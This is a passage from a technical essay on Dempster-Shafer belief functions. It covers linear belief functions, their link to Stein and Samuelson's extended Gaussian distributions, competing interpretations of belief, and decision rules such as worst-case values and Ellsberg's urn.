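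Dempster proposed belief functions of this kind, and Liping Liu developed them further. *Knowledge Representation and Integration for Portfolio Evaluation Using Linear Belief Functions* (Liu, Shenoy and Shenoy, 2006) describes them geometrically. The truth certainly lies on some flat, which may be a point, a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. Smaller parallel flats divide this flat, and a normal distribution describes which one contains the truth. In the paper's example, y = 10 − 0.8x + e, where e is a normal error with standard deviation 5. The equation confines (x, y, e) to a plane, and the focal sets are the parallel lines in this plane along which e is constant.

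Belief and plausibility have their usual meanings. For the sensor that measures x, they are as follows.

| Event | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| x is between 1 and 3 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| y is positive | 0 | 1 |
| x is below 3 and y is positive | 0 | 0.84 |

The first event consists of whole vertical lines, so every focal set lies entirely inside or outside it, and belief equals plausibility. The other two events cut across the lines and contain no whole line. The focal sets here are parallel and never overlap, unlike {a, b} and {b, c, d} in the running example, which share the answer b.

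These lines are not compact, so the demonic representation theorem for infinite spaces does not cover them. The angelic version applies because they are closed.

### Two sensors that measure different things

A second sensor, independent of the first, reports that x + y is 5, again with a normal error of variance 1. Its focal sets are the diagonal lines on which x + y is constant. Dempster's rule draws one line from each sensor and takes their intersection. A vertical line x = c meets a diagonal line x + y = s at exactly one point, (c, s − c), so there is no conflict to discard.

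The combined state is therefore an ordinary normal distribution over points. The mean of x is still 2 and its variance 1. Since y = s − c, its mean is 5 − 2 = 3 and its variance is 1 + 1 = 2. The covariance of x and y is −1, because for a given sum, raising x lowers y by the same amount. Neither sensor alone gives any belief that y is positive, but together they give that a probability of 0.98.

The control theorist Jan Willems studied the same operation under the name "interconnection". Stein and Samuelson (2024), in *A Categorical Treatment of Open Linear Systems*, recall his condition for interconnecting two systems by intersection alone: their unknown directions must together span the whole space. After interconnection, only directions unknown in both systems remain unknown. Here one sensor leaves the vertical direction unknown and the other a diagonal one. These two directions span the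 plane, and neither sensor leaves the other's direction unknown, so no direction remains unknown after interconnection.

Willems's example is a resistor in which the voltage equals the resistance times the current, plus thermal noise. This relation alone gives no distribution for either the voltage or the current. But if the resistance is 5 ohms, the noise has variance 0.25, and we apply exactly 10 volts, the current is normally distributed with mean 2 amps and variance 0.01.

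### Two reports on the same quantity

Now suppose two independent sensors measure x but not y. They report 2 and 4, each with variance 1. All the focal sets are vertical lines, and two vertical lines meet only if they are the same line. Two independent draws from normal distributions are equal with probability 0, so the degree of conflict is 1 and the finite version of Dempster's rule gives no result.

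The rule for linear belief functions multiplies probability densities instead. The density at c measures how probable it is that the line lies near c, relative to the width of the region considered. Up to constants, the product is

$$e^{-(c-2)^2/2}\,e^{-(c-4)^2/2}=e^{-1}\,e^{-(c-3)^2}.$$

After rescaling, this is the normal density with mean 3 and variance ½. The position along the line remains completely unknown because neither sensor measured y.

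We can justify the product by treating two lines as matching if they are within a small distance h of each other, then letting h shrink to 0. The result depends on how we define a near match. If we instead required the ratio of the two values to be within h of 1, the density would gain a factor of |c| and the mean would be about 3.17. Stein and Samuelson note that conditioning on equality is generally fragile for this reason, but that the answer is unambiguous for normal distributions. The convention there is to condition on a linear equation, such as a difference of 0.

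Rescaling hides disagreement here too, as in Zadeh's example of the two doctors. Reports of 2 and 20 would combine into a mean of 11 with the same variance of ½. The disagreement shows only in the constant in front of the product, which falls from e⁻¹ to e⁻⁸¹, and rescaling removes that constant.

### Adding precisions

The same matrix calculation covers both pairs of sensors. The precision of a normal variable is 1 divided by its variance, and a completely unknown quantity has precision 0. For several variables, precision is a matrix, which is the inverse of the matrix of variances and covariances whenever that inverse exists. Combining independent reports adds their precision matrices. For the sensors that measure x and x + y, this gives

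$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The last matrix has the variances of x and y on its diagonal and their covariance off the diagonal, as before. Neither of the original matrices has an inverse, because each sensor leaves one direction unknown. The precisions of the two reports on x add up to 2, which gives the variance of ½.

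Liu, Shenoy and Shenoy use a closely related matrix and represent total ignorance by a matrix of zeros. Combining this zero matrix with other evidence leaves that evidence unchanged, as in the finite theory. An earlier paper, *Propagation of Gaussian Belief Functions* (Liu, 1995), defines combination by Dempster's rule and shows that the calculations satisfy the Shafer-Shenoy axioms. When these axioms hold, we can break a problem with many variables into smaller calculations with a few variables each.

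### The same objects in another theory

In *A Category for Unifying Gaussian Probability and Nondeterminism*, Stein and Samuelson (2023) define almost the same objects without discussing belief functions. Their "extended Gaussian distribution" consists of a linear subspace D, which contains the directions about which we know nothing, and a normal distribution on the quotient by D. Each point of this quotient represents an entire flat parallel to D.

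These flats are the focal sets of a linear belief function, and the distribution on the quotient is the normal distribution across them. If that distribution has zero variance in some direction, the truth is certain to lie on a flat smaller than the whole space. The special cases of the two models also correspond.

| What we know | Focal sets | Subspace D |
|---|---|---|
| A normal distribution for every variable | Single points | Only the zero vector |
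| An exact linear equation | One flat | The directions along it |
| A linear equation with normal error | Parallel flats | The directions along them |
| Nothing | The whole space | The whole space |

The two theories specify a state with the same information, but they don't assign numbers to all the same events. Stein and Samuelson follow Willems in giving a probability only to events made up of whole flats, for which belief and plausibility are equal. Belief functions also give bounds for the other events, such as the plausibility of 0.84 for "x is below 3 and y is positive".

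The interpretation of D also differs. Stein and Samuelson say that a point in D is picked nondeterministically, but they also describe D as a generalized uniform distribution. They use D in place of the "improper priors" of Bayesian statistics, which spread a constant density over an infinite line, so their total probability isn't 1. In their example, a scale with error variance 25 shows 40 for an object's mass. With a prior of mean 50 and variance 100, the updated mean is 42 and the updated variance is 20. With complete prior ignorance, the mean is 40 and the variance is 25. A belief function gives the same answer without treating the unknown mass as uniformly distributed.

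Stein and Samuelson also allow for contradictions. If two exact measurements put x at 2 and at 4, their model returns a failure symbol, which corresponds to the case where Dempster's rule is undefined.

### Running steps in sequence

A step in this model applies a linear map, adds normal noise and may add new unknown directions. Write a state as ψ + D, where ψ is the normal part. If a step applies the matrix A and then adds independent noise χ and unknown directions E, the result is

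$$A(\psi+D)+(\chi+E)=(A\psi+\chi)+(A[D]+E).$$

Here A[D] is the image of D under A, and A[D] + E is the set of all sums of a vector from A[D] and a vector from E. The result has the same form as the original state, so we can apply another step to it.

Suppose x is unknown and y has mean 3 and variance 1. A step replaces (x, y) by (x, x + y) and then adds independent noise of variance 1 to each coordinate. This turns the unknown direction from horizontal to diagonal. Each new coordinate is completely unknown on its own, but the second minus the first has mean 3 and variance 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

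Noise along an unknown direction has no effect on the state. Shifting the number line by any amount moves each point but leaves the line as a whole the same, so if x can be any number, x plus noise can also be any number. But noise across the flats moves each flat to a different parallel flat, which adds to the variance.

Composition works because linear maps keep parallel flats parallel, and adding noise only shifts them. Stein (2022) calls it "surprising" that linear relations extend so smoothly to probability, since chance and nondeterminism usually combine badly.

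But the argument about shifting the line assumes that the adversary can pick a point after the noise. The adversary has less control if it must pick a number before noise of variance 1 moves that number. The lowest probabilities for where the number lands are then as follows.

| Event | Lowest probability |
|---|---|
| Outside the range 0 to 2 | 0.32 |
| Outside both 0 to 1 and 2 to 3 | 0.52 |
| At least one of these | 0.62 |
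| Both of these | 0.13 |

If these were beliefs, the two-event inequality would require 0.62 to be at least 0.32 + 0.52 − 0.13, which is about 0.70, so the exact result is not a belief function. The linear model replaces it with total ignorance, which gives all four events belief 0. The family is closed under composition because it discards information it can't represent, so these bounds are safe but loose.

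Probabilities of whole flats lose nothing in this way. If we keep both the original number c and the final number r, the difference r − c has mean 0 and variance 1 whether the adversary picks before or after the noise. Stein and Samuelson's journal article accordingly models a "lack of information" instead of an adversary's options. The model merges two answers when the available information can't distinguish them.

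Merging answers and tracing options can give different results for arbitrary sets. In one of the article's examples, an input can lead to only two of three final answers, but the merging rule treats all three as indistinguishable. The two methods agree for linear relations without noise, because parallel flats are either identical or have no point in common.

Stein and Samuelson also prove that running steps in sequence is a form of interconnection. We describe each step by a joint state of its input and output, with complete ignorance about the input. The focal flats of two successive steps always meet, so we can intersect them as Dempster's rule does and then drop the intermediate variable. In this family, then, sequential composition, the basic operation of program semantics, is a case of combination by Dempster's rule. *Graphical Quadratic Algebra* (2024) gives equations for calculating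 with diagrams of these systems, and extends them to a model that includes conditioning.

### What the family leaves out

A single number in this model either has a normal distribution or is completely unknown. The model has no open choice between two answers, or even between all the numbers from 0 to 1, because a subspace that contains a non-zero vector extends to infinity in both directions. It therefore can't express the running example, or a robot whose chance of success is somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9. The earlier proof that order independence would turn every open choice into a fair coin toss doesn't apply, because the model has neither two-way choices nor coin tosses.

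In a linear belief function, the result of chance also can't change the available options except by shifting them. Every draw leaves a flat with the same directions, whereas in the running example heads leaves two options and tails leaves three. A sensor that works with probability 0.9 and otherwise reveals nothing is outside the family, because its focal sets would be parallel lines when it works and the whole plane when it doesn't. This rules out discounting, the usual remedy for conflicting reports.

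Finally, every step must be linear, so a program can't take one action if x is positive and another if it is negative. Willems also considered nonlinear systems, such as a market with uncertain supply and demand curves. Stein and Samuelson suggest a way to extend their approach to such systems but leave the details to future work.

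## What the numbers mean and how to act on them

On a finite set, every belief function is a state of the mixed-choice model and assigns the same worst-case values to payoffs. This does not determine what a degree of belief means. Logicians can give every formula a number and study formulas by arithmetic, but formulas are still not numbers. Smith (2022), in *Respecting evidence*, makes the same point about the mapping from belief functions to sets of distributions. We can use the mapping to borrow results from probability theory without treating belief functions and sets of distributions as the same thing.

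People who use belief functions disagree about whether the numbers are bounds on a probability, measures of evidence, probabilities of a proof, or degrees of belief with no underlying probability. A model in which an adversary chooses after a chance event fits some of these interpretations much better than others.

### Bounds on an unknown probability

Suppose a ball may be red, black or yellow, and we know only the probabilities of "red" and "not red". The best lower bound for any other event is the probability of the largest event inside it whose probability we know. For "black" this is 0. Smets, describing work by Joseph Halpern and Ronald Fagin, notes that such bounds always form a belief function when the set of answers is finite. Reading beliefs as lower bounds works best in this case, which also fits the mixed model if we treat whatever fixes the missing probabilities as the adversary.

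The main objection is that there may be no probability to bound. In the earlier example, Betty says that a tree fell on Shafer's car, and witnesses like her are reliable 90% of the time. That frequency describes witnesses and doesn't measure how often trees fall on this car when someone like Betty reports it. There is no obvious class of cases in which we could count that. "There is no P(A)," Shafer writes. On this view, we can still calculate the credal set, but the distributions in it don't describe anything.

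### Evidence and proof

Shafer instead compares evidence to a partly reliable witness or a coded message. The strength of this reading is that it needs probabilities only where we have some experience to base them on. Judea Pearl objected that we care more about how probable a claim is than about how probable it is that the evidence implies the claim. Shafer replies that we often can't construct a convincing probability for the claim itself, but grants that Pearl's objection would be "very cogent" if we had evidence for all the probabilities involved. The case for this reading therefore weakens once good base rates are available.

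Pearl interprets belief in a claim as the ordinary probability that the claim can be proved. In the running example, heads lets us prove "a or b" and tails lets us prove "b, c or d". Sometimes we can prove neither a claim nor its negation, so the beliefs in the two can add up to less than 1. This interpretation is the closest to mixed choice, because a claim can be proved from the result of the toss exactly when the adversary cannot make it false.

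Shafer objects that talk of proof suggests a permanent link between the chance event and the question, whereas the link in Betty's testimony is only transitory. Listening to more witnesses like Betty won't prove 90% of the time that a tree fell on the car.

Smets raises a different problem, about updating. If we learn that one claim is provable, the probability that another is provable is the belief in both divided by the belief in the first. This is the Geometric rule, and it can give a different answer from Dempster conditioning. In the running example, {a, b} and {a, b, c} both have belief 0.7. Only heads lets us prove either one, so if we can prove {a, b, c}, we can certainly prove {a, b}, and the Geometric rule gives 1. Dempster conditioning on {a, b, c} leaves the belief in {a, b} at 0.7. To get 0.7 on Pearl's reading, we have to add the new fact to the premises of every proof, instead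 of keeping only the cases in which we could already prove it.

### Belief without probability

Smets's transferable belief model starts from degrees of belief and doesn't derive them from any underlying probability. It is called transferable because the mass on a set moves to a smaller set when new information rules out some of the set's members.

Smets argues for the theory with a story about a guard in a power plant who sees two unfamiliar alarms. According to the manual, one means that circuit C is in state C1 or C2, and the other means that circuit D is in state D1, D2 or D3. The guard knows nothing else about the circuits. A Bayesian guard might give C1 probability ½ and D1 probability ⅓. But according to the next page, C is in state C1 exactly when D is in state D1. The Bayesian has to change one of the numbers and has no evidence about which. In Smets's model both states start with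 belief 0, so the guard doesn't need to change either number.

It is hard to say what a belief of 0.7 means. Shafer argues that we need standard examples to compare our evidence with, and that ideally these examples should also justify the rules. Smets accepts that beliefs should equal frequencies when we know the frequencies, which provides a scale. But Shafer points out that this doesn't justify the rescaling in Dempster's rule. In Smets's theory nobody makes the open choice, and the mass on {b, c, d} is support that nobody has yet had reason to move to a smaller set.

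### Two uses with different operations

Halpern and Fagin (1992) distinguish between using belief functions to represent states of opinion and using them to represent pieces of evidence, a distinction Kennes takes up. They call the first use generalized probability and argue that each use needs its own operations, so that opinions are conditioned distribution by distribution and evidence is combined by Dempster's rule. Denœux and Shenoy accept this division in *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* (2020). They say that the credal-set reading is incompatible with Dempster's rule, and build a decision theory for the evidence use alone.

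So many disputes about belief functions go unresolved because the two uses share the same static mathematics of mass, belief and plausibility, so a table of beliefs doesn't show which use its author has in mind. Mixed choice, as computer scientists normally use it, belongs with generalized probability. The embedding gives that use a clear meaning, but it isn't evidence against the other use.

### Does evidence call for masses or for sets of distributions?

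Many philosophers who find single probabilities too precise have turned to sets of distributions. Smith argues that belief functions are simpler and respect evidence better. One argument uses two detective stories. In the first, a detective has hidden microphones in ten places and hears a woman's voice, but a fault hides which microphone picked it up. There is a 10% chance that the voice came from the crime scene. Smith puts mass 0.1 on the female suspects and 0.9 on all the suspects. In the second, a gang chose the culprit by tossing a biased coin, with a 10% chance of a woman and a 90% chance of a man. Here Smith puts mass 0.1 on the women and 0.9 on the men. The belief that a man did it is 0 in the first story and 0.9 in the second.

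When the recording raises belief in a woman to 0.1 and leaves belief in a man at 0, the lowest probabilities in the corresponding set of distributions change in the same way. The highest probability for a man falls to 0.9, and so does the plausibility of a man. Smith cites the fall in the highest probability to claim that a set of distributions can't represent this response. Smith anticipates the reply that the lowest probability for a man stays at 0, and answers that defenders of sets of distributions usually insist that more than the lowest values matters. The argument is therefore about which number deserves to be called a degree of belief, and doesn't show that either model can represent something the other can't.

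Smith's argument about vagueness is stronger. Defenders of sets of distributions often argue that vague evidence calls for vague beliefs, but Smith replies that the evidence in their examples is usually nonspecific rather than vague. If a reliable source reveals only that the culprit was a woman, the evidence gives definite support to the set of women and none to any particular woman. Similarly, a parent who hears that someone at school was caught smoking has no reason to accuse their own child. We have to describe such evidence as indecision among many distributions only if we assume that beliefs must be made of distributions.

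The hardest case for sets of distributions is one in which they never learn. A test tube contains chemical X or chemical Y, and we know nothing about how common either is. A test that is 90% accurate reports X. If x is the initial probability of X, Bayes's rule changes it to

$$\frac{0.9x}{0.9x+0.1(1-x)}.$$

Since x could be anything from 0 to 1, so can the result, and more tests don't help. Philosophers call this "belief inertia". Smith instead combines total ignorance with mass 0.9 on X and 0.1 on the full set, which gives X a belief of 0.9. (If an inaccurate test always names the wrong chemical, the 0.1 belongs on Y, but the belief in X is the same.)

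Each answer is correct for a different group of tubes. Among all tubes, 90% of the reports are correct, whatever the tubes contain. Among the tubes reported as X, the share that contain X depends on how common X is. If only one tube in 100 contains it, the share is about 8%. To accept Smith's 0.9, we therefore have to keep relying on the test's overall accuracy after seeing which result it gave, just as Shafer keeps relying on the chances of the codes after a message arrives.

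Smith takes the same step with a puzzle from the philosopher Roger White, which is structured like the boxer and wrestler example. A friend who knows whether a claim is true writes the true answer on the heads side of a fair coin and the false answer on the tails side, then hides which side is which. The coin lands with "true" showing. Dempster conditioning keeps the belief in heads at ½ but raises the belief in the claim from 0 to ½. White thinks that the toss should not affect our opinion of the claim. Smith answers that the toss is a kind of testimony with a 50% chance of being correct. If the friend had written the true answer on one face of a 100-sided die and the false answer on the other 99, the answer that came up would have only a 1% chance of being true, so the roll would be strong evidence about the claim.

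### Ellsberg's urn

A Bayesian will ask why the open choice shouldn't get a distribution too, since decisions have to be made. Dempster himself wrote in the foreword to Shafer's 1976 book that statisticians must be ready to turn vaguer beliefs into additive probabilities. The best-known reply comes from an example that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The masses are ⅓ on {red} and ⅔ on {black, yellow}. Each bet below pays 1 if it wins.

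| Bet | Worst-case value | Best-case value |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

People often prefer red to black, and the same people often prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". No single distribution allows both preferences. Let q be the probability of black. Preferring red to black requires q to be below ⅓. "Red or yellow" has probability 1 − q, so preferring "black or yellow" to it requires q to be above ⅓. Risk aversion can't explain the pattern either, because every bet has the same two payoffs. Worst-case values do reproduce it, since red has ⅓ and black has 0, while "black or yellow" has ⅔ and "red or yellow" has ⅓.

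A Bayesian can still call these preferences a mistake, because the example shows only that sensible people treat an open choice differently from a chance event, not that they should. The example also doesn't fit the chance-then-choice reading literally, since someone filled the urn before the draw. The order makes no difference for a single draw, because choosing the number of black balls in advance allows the same range of probabilities as choosing between black and yellow after a draw that isn't red. It would matter for repeated draws from the same urn.

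### Ways of deciding

People don't always choose the option with the best worst-case value. Denœux and Shenoy describe a choice between two urns of 1,000 numbered balls. One has exactly one ball with each number, and the other has an unknown mixture. Many people who will win $100 if number 687 comes up choose the unknown urn, although its worst-case value is 0. In another experiment, an urn holds n balls of up to six colours, exactly one ball is red, and people win if they name the colour drawn. Everyone chose red when n was 7 or less, but several people switched to another colour when n was 8 or more.

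A compromise is to give weight w to the best payoff in each focal set and 1 − w to the worst:

$$\sum_Q m(Q)\Big[(1-w)\min_{x\in Q}f(x)+w\max_{x\in Q}f(x)\Big].$$

Someone with w = 0.15 would have the usual preferences about Ellsberg's urn, choose the unknown urn of 1,000 balls, and switch away from red at exactly n = 8. In mixed choice, this weight means a 15% chance that a helper makes the open choice and an 85% chance that an adversary does.

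Smets uses belief functions to represent opinions but converts them into ordinary probabilities for betting, by splitting each mass equally among the members of its focal set. Smets justifies this with an example in which a fair coin toss decides which of two friends will visit you tonight, and you want to buy the drink your visitor will prefer. You could work out betting probabilities for each friend and average them, or average your beliefs first and then convert the result. Smets requires both methods to agree. Equal splitting is the only conversion that meets this requirement, treats the options symmetrically and gives impossible events probability 0.

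Denœux and Shenoy allow people to be undecided. They adapt the standard axioms of expected utility, replacing single outcomes with focal sets and using Dempster's rule to simplify lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries. Suppose someone is offered a prize that is either $100 or nothing, and knows nothing more about it. They might prefer it to a lottery with up to a 0.2 chance of winning $100, prefer the lottery if the chance is at least 0.3, and have no preference in between. The value of the unknown prize is then the interval from 0.2 to 0.3. One option is better than another if both ends of its interval are at least as high and one is higher. If one interval lies strictly inside the other, the theory doesn't rank them.

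In the table, the last column uses the running example with payoffs of 1, 4, 2 and 10.

| Rule | Red | Black | Red or yellow | Black or yellow | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| Weight 0.15 on the best | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 1.975 |
| Equal split | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 3.35 |
| Interval, weights 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.20 | 0.40 to 0.53 | 0.67 | 1.75 to 2.65 |

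Suppose someone can choose between the running example and a sure payment of 2. They would take the payment if they used the worst case or the weight of 0.15, and refuse it if they split masses equally, while the interval rule does not determine a choice.

Equal splitting can't explain Ellsberg's preferences, because it produces an ordinary probability distribution. It also depends on how finely we describe the options. If we list pale yellow and dark yellow separately, black falls from ⅓ to 2/9. The guard in the power plant would bet on C1 at ½ and on D1 at ⅓, even after learning that they occur together. Smets accepts this and says that betting probabilities depend on which bets are on offer. But if the bets came one at a time, the guard could buy a ticket on C1 for 0.45 and then sell one on D1 for 0.38, losing 0.07 for certain.

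The worst-case and weighted rules use only the best and worst members of a focal set. Denœux and Shenoy defend ignoring the other members in cases of complete ignorance. An unknown prize from {$0, $999, $1,000} looks better than one from {$0, $1, $1,000}, but someone who knows only the sets has no consistent reason to prefer either. For example, across four possible states, one plan could pay $0, $1, $1,000 and $1,000 while another pays $0, $0, $999 and $1,000. The first plan is never worse, even though its set of prizes looks less attractive. Other plans with the same two sets reverse the comparison. Assuming that only the best and worst prizes matter also reduces how many numbers the decision maker must supply. With four possible prizes, the general theory needs 24, this assumption reduces that to 14, and constant weights reduce it to 4.

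### What betting arguments show

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti argued that anyone whose prices break the rules of probability can be led to accept one. The argument works if we treat beliefs as prices for both buying and selling. In Ellsberg's urn, a person would then sell tickets on black and on yellow for nothing, and buy a ticket on "black or yellow" for ⅔. The payoffs cancel, so the person loses ⅔ whichever ball is drawn.

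The argument fails if people buy at the belief and sell at the plausibility. Any distribution in the credal set gives every event a probability between its belief and its plausibility. Under that distribution, each trade has an expected profit of at least 0, so the trades together can't lose money in every case. Shafer asks why anyone should have to name a single price for buying and selling, or agree to bet at all, and calls de Finetti's argument a series of "non sequiturs".

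People who decide by worst-case values have to value all their holdings together. Otherwise, someone who owns a ticket on black and a ticket on yellow might value each at 0 and swap each for a penny, even though the two tickets together are worth ⅔.

Betting arguments don't favour belief functions over other lower probabilities either. Dempster's three-answer example has a negative mass, so it isn't a belief function, but its bounds are just as safe to use as buying prices because the distribution that gives each answer ⅓ satisfies them all. A gap between buying and selling prices also doesn't protect someone who updates those prices badly, as the three prisoners example showed for Dempster conditioning.

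### Averages over many trials

Ordinary probabilities have a link to experience through the law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent trials settles at the expected value. Maccheroni and Marinacci (2005), in *A Strong Law of Large Numbers for Capacities*, prove a version for belief functions. Let X₁, X₂ and so on be bounded payoffs that are identically distributed and independent in pairs, with both conditions stated in terms of belief. Then the following has belief 1:

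$$\int X_1\,d\mathrm{Bel}\;\le\;\liminf_{n}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}X_j\;\le\;\limsup_{n}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}X_j\;\le\;\int X_1\,d\mathrm{Pl}.$$

The two outer terms are the lower and upper Choquet integrals, the worst-case and best-case values. The theorem requires that the belief function satisfy a continuity condition, or that the payoffs be continuous or take finitely many values. The averages need not converge, and in some cases the belief that they never converge is 1.

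The proof depends on the chance-then-choice form. Maccheroni and Marinacci represent the belief function by a random set, so that each trial draws a set of permitted payoffs. The average of these sets approaches the interval between the two integrals, by an existing law of large numbers for random sets. The running average of any sequence of picks from the sets must therefore end up in that interval.

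Suppose we draw from a long series of urns like Ellsberg's and count black balls. About a third of the draws are red. An adversary who picks the colour of the rest can hold the proportion of black at any value from 0 to ⅔, or prevent it from settling. For example, if the adversary alternates between black and yellow, making each stretch ten times as long as the last, the proportion swings forever between about 0.06 and 0.61.

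This gives both numbers a meaning in terms of frequencies, even when the open choices follow no pattern. It also gives the evidence reading a little support. If 90% of witnesses are reliable and the rest may say anything, at least 90% of all their statements will be true in the long run, whatever the statements are about. But as with the chemical test, this guarantees nothing about a group of statements selected by what the witnesses said.

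### Learning about a repeated process

De Finetti also proved a theorem about people who think that the order of a series of trials makes no difference to its probability. They must reason as if every trial independently followed the same distribution, with a prior probability for what that distribution is. Epstein and Seo (2015), in *Exchangeable capacities, parameters and incomplete theories*, extend this to people who value payoffs by the Choquet integral of a belief function. They assume that the order of trials doesn't matter, and they weaken the independence axiom of expected-utility theory. The belief function κ for the whole series then has the form

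$$\kappa=\int \nu^{\infty}\,d\mu(\nu).$$

Here ν is a belief function for a single trial, ν^∞ is the belief function for an infinite sequence of independent repetitions of that trial, and μ is a unique probability distribution over the possible ν. The trials therefore share a belief function instead of a probability distribution, and even someone who knew it exactly could give only bounds on the probability of the next result.

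Epstein and Seo illustrate this with a policy maker who studies many markets, each with two firms that might enter. Each firm has a random cost between 0 and 1 that the policy maker can't see. If both costs are at most 0.6, there are two stable outcomes: both firms enter, or neither does. Otherwise neither enters. Both costs are at most 0.6 with probability 0.6² = 0.36, so {both, neither} has mass 0.36 and {neither} has mass 0.64. The policy maker has no theory of how firms end up at one stable outcome rather than the other, or of whether this is similar across markets. This is one of the most natural examples of a belief function as mixed choice, because chance sets the costs and an open choice then selects among the stable outcomes.

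Epstein and Seo assume that preferences come from a belief function, so their theorem doesn't show that reasonable people must have such preferences. The theorem also requires a probability distribution over whatever the markets share, such as the cutoff of 0.6. If the policy maker were wholly ignorant of the cutoff too, the open choice of cutoff would come before the chance event, and the result might no longer be a belief function.
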